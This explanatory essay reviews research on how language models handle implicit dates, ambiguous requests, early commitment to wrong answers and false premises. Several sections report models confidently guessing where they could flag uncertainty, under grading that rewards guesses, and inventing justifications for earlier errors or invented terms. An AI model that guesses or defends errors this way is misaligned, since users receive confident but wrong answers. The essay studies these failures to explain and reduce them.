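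The added sentences describe the planet Venus without naming it, and "Venus" is one of the five options. The model therefore probably wasn't just repeating a word it had just read. This suggests that the description made the name more probable, even though the planet has no bearing on Roman prayers. Venus isn't an absurd answer, so the model may have been fairly close to choosing it without the extra text.

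The experiment shows that irrelevant context can change an answer. It's only an analogy for the mammoth question, where the prompt doesn't mention Wrangel Island and the supposed influence comes from training. In both cases, though, an association would make one answer more probable without making it more correct.

### What undated text teaches about the present

The 2025 post suggests a more general explanation, that the ordinary meaning of "in June" may be hard to learn from training text. When someone writes "in June" on Reddit, readers know which June because they read it soon afterwards. A model may be trained on the same sentence years later, with no date attached and no way to tell how old it is. The 2025 post also raises the objection that GPT-4o learned from the same kind of text and did better.

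One commenter doubted that the lack of dates was enough to explain the error. The commenter described a game in which a player gets newspaper cuttings from a fictional country, its fourteen-month calendar and the current date, and has to say who was king in the month of "nontis". The player might name the wrong king but would know that the question was about the most recent nontis. That seems right, although GPT-4.1 lacked the current date and the player's lifetime of hearing people talk about months.

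In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used two measures of how much a network can learn about the present from text like this. The first uses verb tense. After the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was" or "were"; after "In 2040 there", it should prefer "is", "are" or "will". The model's implied year, the one its verb tenses suggest is current, is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. The second measure is the stated year, which the model gives when a prompt calls for the current year, averaged over ten wordings.

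In 13 pretrained networks, the implied year was off from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. An earlier method, which compares monthly versions of a text and picks the month whose version the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. Other sentence patterns gave similar results, including some with the verb before the year.

The model learns the implied year in pretraining. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year occurs with each tense in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open model trained on two successive collections of text. Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" gave an implied year of 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second. The one-billion-parameter model's implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 between the two training stages, and the seven-billion-parameter model's moved from 2022 to 2024. A model can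 learn this from undated text because sentences like "In 2015 there was" contain both the year and the tense.

The models gave a consistent year only after training on example replies. After pretraining alone, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years between prompt wordings, and the larger model's averaged 2016. Neither assigned more than about 6% probability to its top year. After training on example replies, both gave 2023 for every wording, with probabilities of 60% and 52.5%.

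To find the cause, the researchers retrained the smaller model on altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model consistently gave the year as 2021. When they added a constant to every four-digit number, the year it gave shifted by the same amount. Training a model to follow instructions therefore makes it converge on one year, and the years in the example replies largely determine which one.

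The implied year and the stated year also seem to depend on different processes inside the network. The researchers traced the larger model's implied year to a single direction in its internal activity at the last token of the year, which they could swap between prompts to change the tense. The parts of the network that mattered for the stated year varied with the wording of the question.

### How a prompt changes the two years

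In the next experiment, the system prompt included the sentence "The current year is [target year]", with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 used as the target. The ordinary one-billion-parameter model gave the stated year for 50.7% of them. A version trained with a dated system prompt did so for 94.6%, and its average error was less than half a year.

The implied year hardly changed. It matched the target in 1.4% of cases for the ordinary model and 1.7% for the specially trained one, and always fell between 2019 and 2030. When the system prompt gave the year as 1988, the specially trained model repeated that year but used verb tenses as if it were 2022.

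Larger models complicate the picture. van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the test on ten others, with the following percentages of exact matches.

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
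| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100 | 53.3 |

The 1.7% figure therefore describes one very small model. Qwen3.5 27B moved its implied year to the right place for more than half the targets, and the much larger commercial models may do better. But the results don't improve steadily with size, and no model in the test matched both years reliably.

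Retraining worked only slightly better than prompting. Of eight models trained on examples with shifted years, three had an implied year within three years of the target, and only one matched it exactly. When the target was 2223, the implied year stayed at 2022. Direct edits to the network's weights could move either year, but moving one barely changed the other.

These findings rule out a strong version of the undated-text explanation, because models do learn a fairly precise sense of the present from text without reliable dates. The findings don't rule out a weaker version, in which a model has an accurate implied year but doesn't use it when it reads "in December". Text like "In 2015 there was" shows which tense goes with a year, but "in June" on its own doesn't show which June the writer meant. The tense prompts didn't test this case, since none contained a month without a year.

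In a side experiment closer to the Obama question, the researchers asked about 18 recurring facts, such as the most recently inaugurated US president or the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The pretrained networks gave the current answer for 4% of the prompts and a real but outdated one for 81%. After training on example replies, the models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave the current answer 25% of the time. So a network whose verb choices imply that the year is 2023 can still name office-holders from years before. This may be because text about earlier office-holders has had longer to accumulate, which would be another form of the popularity explanation, but the experiment didn't test that.

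The study provides no evidence on whether GPT-4.1 mistakes the questions for exam items or whether Gemini reads "in December" as "in some December". Both would be errors about what kind of question is being asked, and a model could make them even if it knew the current year.

### Adding the date

One reader of the 2025 post tried some of its questions in the Claude app with Claude Sonnet 4 and could not reproduce any of the odd answers. The post's writer had gotten some of those answers from Claude models without a system prompt. The app adds a system prompt, and another commenter pointed out that this prompt includes the date.

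In one reply to the Alabama question, with web search ruled out, Claude 4 Sonnet said it had no specific information about changes in June 2025 because its knowledge ended in January of that year. The answer is rather unhelpful, but the model took "June" to mean the latest June, as a person would.

An example with invented numbers shows how a date could have this effect. Suppose that without a date the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the historical reading, a probability of 80%. Suppose also that a stated date favours the present reading by 20 to 1. Then

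$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{5}$$

and the historical reading falls to one chance in six, or about 17%. In log-odds, 1.39 − 3.00 = −1.61. The same date would not be enough for a model that started out at 99%. Its odds would go from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, which still leaves the historical reading at 83%. In the same model, a date might therefore correct the answers to some questions and not to others.

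The current date can be evidence of what a prompt means, even though the app inserts it into every conversation and it reveals nothing about the particular user. It distinguishes a live conversation from a page of exam questions, and it lets the model identify the most recent December. Either could change how much weight the model gives each interpretation.

The app's system prompt contains far more than the date, so these replies don't prove that the date made the difference. A direct test would compare an empty system prompt with one containing only the date. Adding the date should help a great deal if a model's choice of December follows its stated year, but it might do little if the choice follows the habits behind the implied year. In normal use, the stated and implied years are close together, and either would be recent enough to give the right answer about Obama.

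Different settings probably also explain the conflicting results for GPT-5. In the 2025 post's tests, it was worse than GPT-4.1 at giving the human answer. The user with the Wrangel Island theory found that GPT-5 correctly answered the mammoth question and nearly all the others that GPT-4 had got wrong. The post's tests used minimal reasoning and apparently no system prompt, whereas the user talked to GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which has its own instructions and reasoning settings.

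It's hard to say which difference mattered. More reasoning isn't enough by itself, because GPT-5 reasoned at length about the 1860 census before it answered "enslaved". The app isn't enough either, because GPT-4 failed in the same one. In reply to another question there, GPT-4 wrote as if the year were 2023 when it was 2025. The user also identified the model by asking which one was answering, but didn't ask every time, so some replies may be attributed to the wrong model.

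More recent tests confirm that models have trouble with implicit dates. In *RUMBA* (2026), a test of how well models remember what users have told them in Russian or English, accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower for implicit time expressions than for explicit ones. This was true even when the model had the whole dialogue in its context, so it had the information but had trouble connecting it to the question.

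A date in the context can also mislead a model. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and asked about a date on which the newer one was correct. In one example, the older version lists an ice hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one lists him with the Boston Bruins. Each version came with the date it was last revised and the date someone collected a copy. The collection date doesn't affect the correct answer, because fetching an old page today doesn't update it.

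The researchers then swapped the two collection dates, so that the one matching the question's date was next to the older page instead of the newer one. Across 595 pages, the accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when the prompt explicitly said not to choose by collection date. With invented companies and people, which the models could have no prior knowledge of, the losses exceeded 92 points. Prior knowledge therefore can't be the cause, and a model can evidently favor an answer simply because the date next to it matches the question's.

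Reasoning reduced the loss for one of the five, Qwen3.5-35B, from 30.1 to 11.1 points. Oh and colleagues also tested two recent commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found only small effects on the Wikipedia pages. Even with the invented records, where the open models did worst, these two rarely switched to the outdated answer. But every question in the test gives a full date, so the results don't show which December either model would choose if the year were missing.

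## Why a model guesses at an ambiguous request instead of asking

A person who can't tell which December a question is about can ask, but most of the odd December replies used one reading without mentioning another. To do better, a model has to recognise that a request has several readings and then act on that, by asking the user or by stating the assumption behind its answer ("In the 2014 film, ...").

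Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured the two abilities separately. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches. AmbigQA's annotators had found one reading for 425 of these questions and several for the other 575. Su and Cardie sorted the ambiguities into six kinds, plus a category for the rest.

| Kind | What the question leaves open | Example |
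|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several namesakes | "Who is Ben Stone?" |
| Version | Which version of a work | "Who played Annie?" (1982, 1999 or 2014) |
| Scope | The level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" (a continent, a front or a battle) |
| Semantic | The sense of the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" (a translation or a cultural symbol) |
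| Locale | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" (US or UK) |

The December questions belong to the first kind. Models' explanations of why a question was ambiguous mentioned shared names more often than people's explanations did, and mentioned scope much less often.

### Recognition and behaviour

In one setting, Su and Cardie asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they asked the models to answer the question, graded the answers, and had GPT-5 nano label each reply as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The table shows percentages of questions for prompts with no extra text.

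| Model | Ambiguous, and flagged as such | One reading, but flagged as ambiguous | Asked about an ambiguous question | Asked about a question with one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
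| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Eight of the ten models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Seven answered over 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 85.7%.

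The second column weakens the title's claim that the models "know". Qwen2.5-14B called questions ambiguous almost as often when they had one reading as when they had several. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two kinds best, but the difference was only 24 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more for questions with one reading than for ambiguous ones.

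Su and Cardie then added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked even less: Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3% and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question has an answer. (Haiku's rate on questions with one reading fell further, to 0.5%, so its few remaining questions were at least better placed.)

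Some of the models' apparent failure to point out ambiguity may come from the method. The prompt asked for an answer, and a reply that stated its assumption would have counted as a plain answer. The labels are also slightly inconsistent. For questions with one reading, the judge recorded that GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% and never refused or asked a question, yet put only 93.4% in the category for answers without a refusal or a question. An error of six points is large compared with these asking rates, though it wouldn't change the main finding.

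### Newer models and longer tasks

All ten models were old by May 2026, when the results came out, but newer models also tend to answer first. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ambiguous requests without flagging the ambiguity, and the models generally tried to answer in the first turn. On AmbigQA they averaged 0.81 and 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation.

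More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model ask more questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test of unclear programming requests, nearly all models asked fewer questions than the task needed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer with reasoning switched on. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites another test in which ten models asked too little, and this got worse as the conversation went on.

However, the same model can ask far more often in another setting. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let models ask a simulated user up to five questions before answering. GPT-4.1, which had asked about 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test, averaged 1.2 turns of questioning per conversation. Ta and colleagues included only requests whose wording was visibly ambiguous and that had no overwhelmingly likely reading. That selection and a test built around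 asking probably explain much of the difference.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found that the setting also affects how often agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, ask for clarification. They ran five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in four harnesses (the software that supplies the model with context and runs its tools). Over 20,160 runs, how often the agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models.

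When the goal was missing or unclear, agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often than with full instructions. When a restriction was missing or unclear, they completed the task almost as often, but their compliance with the restrictions fell by 73 points. A user who sees only the finished work might not notice the violations. The 73-point drop includes tasks that never mentioned the restriction, so it partly reflects missing information and not just poor judgement.

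Research reports can hide a misreading in much the same way. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines 203 cases from three junior researchers' conversations with a research agent in which they reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of these, the final wording added information. The first wording had lacked a limit on scope in 45% of the 176, a precise term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%.

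When Wen and colleagues removed such details from test questions, three agents, one of them running GPT-5.4, wrote reports that met the original need less well. The two agents whose citations could be checked cited sources about as accurately as before. Even when the agents noticed the missing details, they often went ahead without asking. Their searches relied less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training.

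In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) estimated how much missing details lower a model's score on questions about pictures. They took 653 questions from Korean internet forums, such as "How do I remove this?", and rewrote each one to include the missing details. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%. With the original wording, web search raised the score to only 55.6%. The rewritten questions also described what was in the picture, so part of the gain may have come from making the objects easier to recognize.

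### Why a guess scores better than a question

The leading explanation is the way developers grade models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know" and requests for clarification. A version of the argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

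Suppose a test asks "Who played Annie?" and accepts only the actress from the 1982 film. A model knows all three casts, and it gives the 1982 version a probability of 50%, the 2014 version 30% and the 1999 version 20% (the numbers are invented). If it names the 1982 actress, its expected score is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

If a model replies "It depends on the version" or asks which version the user means, it scores zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05. Under this kind of grading, not answering is never the best choice, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

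If developers reward a model only for correct answers during training, a lucky guess earns a reward and a clarifying question never does, so training makes guesses more probable. Developers may then compare versions of the model on tests graded the same way, and the version that guesses tends to score higher. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong.

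Guessing looks even better on a test that accepts a correct answer to any reading of the question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 75.6% on AmbigQA when any reading counted, but 59.1% when the answer had to match one reading chosen at random as the user's. So 16.5% of its replies would pass the lenient test without answering the question the user meant.

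Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as two, but its own formula makes it three.) Naming the 1982 actress now has an expected score of $0.5 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1$, so "It depends" is the better reply at zero.

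This argument establishes an incentive to guess but doesn't prove that the incentive caused the behaviour. Kalai and colleagues were mainly explaining invented facts. They concede that their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguity, because it depends only on the prompt and the reply, not on what the user meant. An answer about mobile phones, for example, may be wrong if the user meant landlines. Su and Cardie suggest a related cause, that human raters reward replies that look helpful, but they didn't test it by training a model.

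Changing the incentive would not fix everything either. When Baan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that spelled out the intended reading, its accuracy for that reading rose from 59.1% to 68.7%. Another 5.5% of its replies correctly answered a different reading. They suggest that a model can default so strongly to the most prominent reading that the clarification has no effect, perhaps because it can't answer the intended one. Qwen3-8B improved only from 33.1% to 33.7%, so asking the user would have helped it very little.

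### When guessing is the better choice

Outside a test, a question can pay off later in the conversation, but it takes up the user's time. Let $p$ be the probability that an immediate answer is right, $a$ the probability of a right answer after the user has clarified, and $c$ the cost of the delay on the same scale. Asking is worthwhile if

$$a - c > p$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $c = 0.1$, the model should ask about Annie, because $a - c = 0.85$ is more than the 0.5 chance that an immediate answer is right. If one reading were likely enough to raise that chance to 0.9, the model should answer without asking.

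Annotators marked more than half of the AmbigQA questions as ambiguous, but many ambiguous requests probably have only one likely reading. Users also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to state, and often hint at what they want. "I don't know how to start this assignment" is normally a request for help, and asking what the user means would be tiresome. Hota and Jokinen (2025) found in *Implicature in Interaction* that people rated replies as better and more relevant when the prompt had helped the model identify such implied requests.

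Poor recognition of ambiguity is another reason for a model to guess, because a model that misjudges which questions are ambiguous will ask for clarification it doesn't need. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged one of Su and Cardie's questions ambiguous, it would have done so for 62% of the questions that had only one reading.

Ta and colleagues' score gives one point for identifying the right reading and deducts for the length of the model's text and for useless questions. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, averaged 4.1 turns of questioning and found the right reading in 74% of conversations. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 turns and found it in 79%. Overall, K2-Think V2 scored −4.24 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.66, though most of K2-Think's deduction was for the amount of text it wrote.

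Dutta and colleagues count three kinds of mistake separately: wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. Their simulated user has a fixed list of preferences that together fit only one reading of the request. It corrects any assumption that conflicts with them, answers relevant questions, and otherwise tells the model to use its best judgement. The table shows averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA. A conversation is clean if it contains none of the three mistakes.

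| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8 | 63.5 |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6 | 59.8 |
| Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5 | 64.7 |

The instruction to ask removed about two thirds of the wrong assumptions, but the conversations became more than twice as long and fewer of them were clean. GPT-5.4 kept asking about finer details of points the user had already settled, or asked the user to confirm something it had understood correctly. For requests to draw charts from a table, however, the same instruction raised the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%. The table probably limits what there is to ask about.

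Dutta and colleagues wrote the tuned prompt by having a coding assistant look for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations and add instructions against them. The tuned prompt produced the most clean conversations on all three datasets, although the 600 conversations came from those same datasets. Simulated users can't get annoyed, so the three counts are only stand-ins for real dissatisfaction.

### Showing or training the alternatives

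To help a model notice ambiguity, Baan and colleagues sample ten replies to a question, put them into a new prompt, and tell the model to answer, ask or abstain depending on how the replies differ. If some replies name Merry Clayton as the singer on "Gimme Shelter" and others name Lisa Fischer, the model can ask whether the user means the recording or the tour. When they repeated the procedure after any clarification, accuracy rose for all six models they tested, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 59.1% to as much as 69.8%. These figures exclude the questions on which a model abstained, and abstaining accounted for most of the Qwen models' gain.

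The method depends on the ten replies actually differing, which the narrowing effect of post-training may prevent.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, instead trained a model to list the readings and answer each in a single reply. In one example, a passage names several states that ruled Silesia. The user asks about Bohemia, then asks "What other state ruled it?" The desired reply gives Greater Moravia as Bohemia's predecessor, the early Polish state as its successor and the Holy Roman Empire as the ruler in the 14th century.

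The training started from Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and used two rewards. For an ambiguous question, the reward is the share of the accepted answers that the reply contains, so a reply with one of two accepted answers scores 1/2. For a question with one reading, the reward is the share of the reply's answers that are correct, so a reply with one correct answer out of three scores 1/3. The training data needs only the accepted answers, not descriptions of the readings.

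On ambiguous database queries, the untrained model, when told to list the possible interpretations, found every accepted answer for 3.8% of the questions. The trained model did so for 74.1%, and a model almost 60 times as large, given only the instruction, did so for 18.3%. On a second set of database queries, which wasn't used in training, the rate rose from 9.3% to 49.1%. Conventional training on example replies reached only 9.1% on that second set, so the reward-based training seems to have taught the model something more general than the format of one dataset.

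Results were weaker for questions about a passage. The trained model found every accepted answer for 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, up from 45.5%. But for questions with one reading, only 40.7% of the answers it listed were correct, about the same as before training. Saparina and Lapata had trained it on three ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one, which may have led it to treat unambiguous questions as ambiguous.

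Training can also make a model ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question first on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, it was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. Together with the database results, this is the best evidence that rewards affect whether a model asks or guesses, although it doesn't show which rewards produced the original habit of guessing.

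It is less clear which kind of reply users would prefer. Dutta and colleagues would count each answer in a list as a separate assumption, whereas Saparina and Lapata argue that a list saves the user a turn. They had people check whether each stated interpretation matched its answer, and it did in at least 90% of cases. But they didn't test whether users would rather read three answers or reply to one question.

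## How the question's wording and the reply's first words fix the rest

Once a model has guessed at a reading, the guess becomes part of its context and changes the odds for every later token. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of steps,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and an ordinary chat model never goes back to change a token it has written.

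A single word can turn a mild preference between readings into near certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 60% to the historical reading of a December question and 40% to the recent one. It would begin with "Yes" 95% of the time under the historical reading and 5% of the time under the recent one. If it draws "Yes", the weight of the historical reading becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05} \approx 0.97$$

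The explanation that follows will almost always support the historical reading, and a reader who sees only the finished reply can't tell that the model initially gave that reading a probability of 60%.

### A reply that begins "Both statements are"

The user with the Wrangel Island theory asked GPT-4 to say succinctly whether two statements were both false: that the earth revolves around the sun, and that chameleons are mammals. GPT-4 replied that both were false. It explained that chameleons are reptiles and that the earth doesn't revolve around the sun because it *orbits* the sun.

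The user's explanation starts with the question's wording. Replies often reuse the subject and verb of the question, which makes "Both statements are" a likely opening. "False" is one of the few continuations that sound natural after that, and it echoes the question. "Neither both true nor both false" would be correct, but hardly anyone writes that. A speaker might break off with "wait, only one of them is", but writers usually edit out such restarts, so the training text probably contains few of them. The model writes "false" and then goes through the statements one by one. It now has to find something wrong with a true sentence about the earth, so it cites a supposed difference between revolving and orbiting.

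On another attempt, GPT-4 again wrote that both statements were false and then labelled the one about the earth "True". With a different pair, it declared 30031 prime, as it had to if the statement "30031 is not prime" was to be false. (30031 is 59 × 509, and the user says GPT-4 normally gets this right.)

The user didn't look at the probabilities behind these few amusing transcripts. A question about birds comes a little closer to a test. When the user asked whether "Black-capped range more over Korea or China", GPT-4 wrote about black-capped chickadees, which live in North America, instead of black-capped kingfishers. It always answered correctly when told not to echo the question. But without that instruction, it often dropped "more" from "range more over" and still put the chickadees in Asia, so copying the exact phrase can't be the whole cause.

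### Mistakes that the model goes on to defend

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this pattern with 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's (then GPT-3.5).

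That first word is largely a guess. The network does a limited amount of computation per token, but testing a large number for factors or following a route takes many steps in sequence. GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.87%, and they justified every wrong answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 wasn't prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 wasn't a factor. Overall, GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of its own false claims when it saw them in isolation, and ChatGPT rejected 67.37%.

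The low accuracy figures partly reflect the test's design. The correct answer was "Yes" for every prime and "No" for everything else, so a model that tended toward the wrong answer would score very poorly. Rejecting a false claim also generally meant answering "No", which could inflate the score of a model that habitually says "No". But that habit can't explain the results on the senator and flight questions, where the models had first wrongly said "Yes".

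The best evidence that the order matters comes from adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10% on the questions about primes and 30% on those about flights. Raising the temperature made little difference.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated a failure to correct an error from a lack of knowledge by putting the same error in two places. In one example, the sentence "The answer is 3" follows the question of what 1 + 1 is. When the sentence was in the user's message, the model corrected it. When it was in the model's own reply, the model simply ended its turn. Tsui defines the blind spot as

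$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own replies than for the same errors in the user's messages. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's messages would recover from only about 28 in its own replies.

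Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the ability to correct the error. Tsui traces the problem to the example replies used in post-training. The typical example in ordinary collections contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while the medians in two collections written by reasoning models were 30 and 170 per example. Training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

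Planted errors may be unusually easy to spot. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Rates were probably much higher in the snowballing study because its checks isolated a single claim.

A model doesn't always follow an early mistake, either. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took a model's correct solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Task difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. On the arithmetic problems, the model usually continued as if the altered step weren't there.

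The 3.9% figure seems hard to reconcile with Tsui's blind spot, which also appeared on school arithmetic. One likely reason for the difference is that Tsui's planted errors had already led to a wrong answer, while Gemma still had the rest of its solution to write.

A model sometimes starts with a wrong first word even though the right answer is more probable overall. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer, Saint Basil's Cathedral, had about half the probability, but it was split between several openings, including "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). "Mos", which begins a different answer, had 0.312, more than any of those openings. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers across nine post-trained models, the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens that fitted the right answer, and this share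 rose with model size.

In about four fifths of those cases, though, the model's first token fit the right answer and the error came later, as in "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have come from other Adams, so these cases are weak evidence that the model had the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also reports that editing the models' internal computation restored the right first token in 83% to 93% of failures but produced a correct full answer in only 31% to 38%.

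### Questions with a false premise

The mistake can also come from the user. The same ChatGPT user asked GPT-4 whether a Chekhov story was usually called "The Lady with the Purple Dog" or "The Lady with the Mauve Dog" in English. The story is called "The Lady with the Dog", and the user had made up the colour. GPT-4 chose purple and explained that mauve would sound more old-fashioned.

A question of this form presupposes that one of the two titles is right. It also invites a reply that begins "The typical English translation is", and the easiest way to continue from there is to name a colour.

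Jung and Gonen (2026) tested presuppositions on a large scale in *PhantomBench*. They recombined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. Some prompts asked whether the thing existed, and others assumed it did. The table gives the percentage of replies that neither declined nor expressed doubt, for about 1,000 invented technical terms.

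| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where is it from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, accepted about one invented term in 16 when asked directly whether it existed, but explained the meaning of two in five. Llama is an exception, because it declined questions about dates and places more often than direct questions about existence. It also declined relatively often when the thing was real, so its low figures partly reflect a general tendency to decline. Jung and Gonen note that web search often helps, presumably because a search for an invented name finds nothing.

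Models differ even more on questions that make no sense. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports results for BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37% and GPT-4o mini 2%. Three models graded the replies and agreed about 80% of the time. One grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, though a lenient grader could hardly explain a gap this wide.

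How firmly the user states the premise also matters. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into prompts at five levels of firmness, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning on, six models from 2025 left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged on average, and 37% to 70% at the firmest level. However, the firmest prompts are writing assignments, so a model may support a claim because the prompt asks it to, even if it could have recognised the claim as false.

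A model that objected to everything would get full marks on a test made up entirely of false premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that methods which catch more false premises also tend to reject more true ones. When they had Gemini 3 Flash check premises from questions about cancer, it rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones.

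In a sample of 100 real chatbot questions, only about 13 had a false premise. Wang and colleagues therefore weight a method's scores on the two kinds of question, each from 1 to 5, as

$$0.13\,V_{\text{false}} + 0.87\,V_{\text{true}}$$

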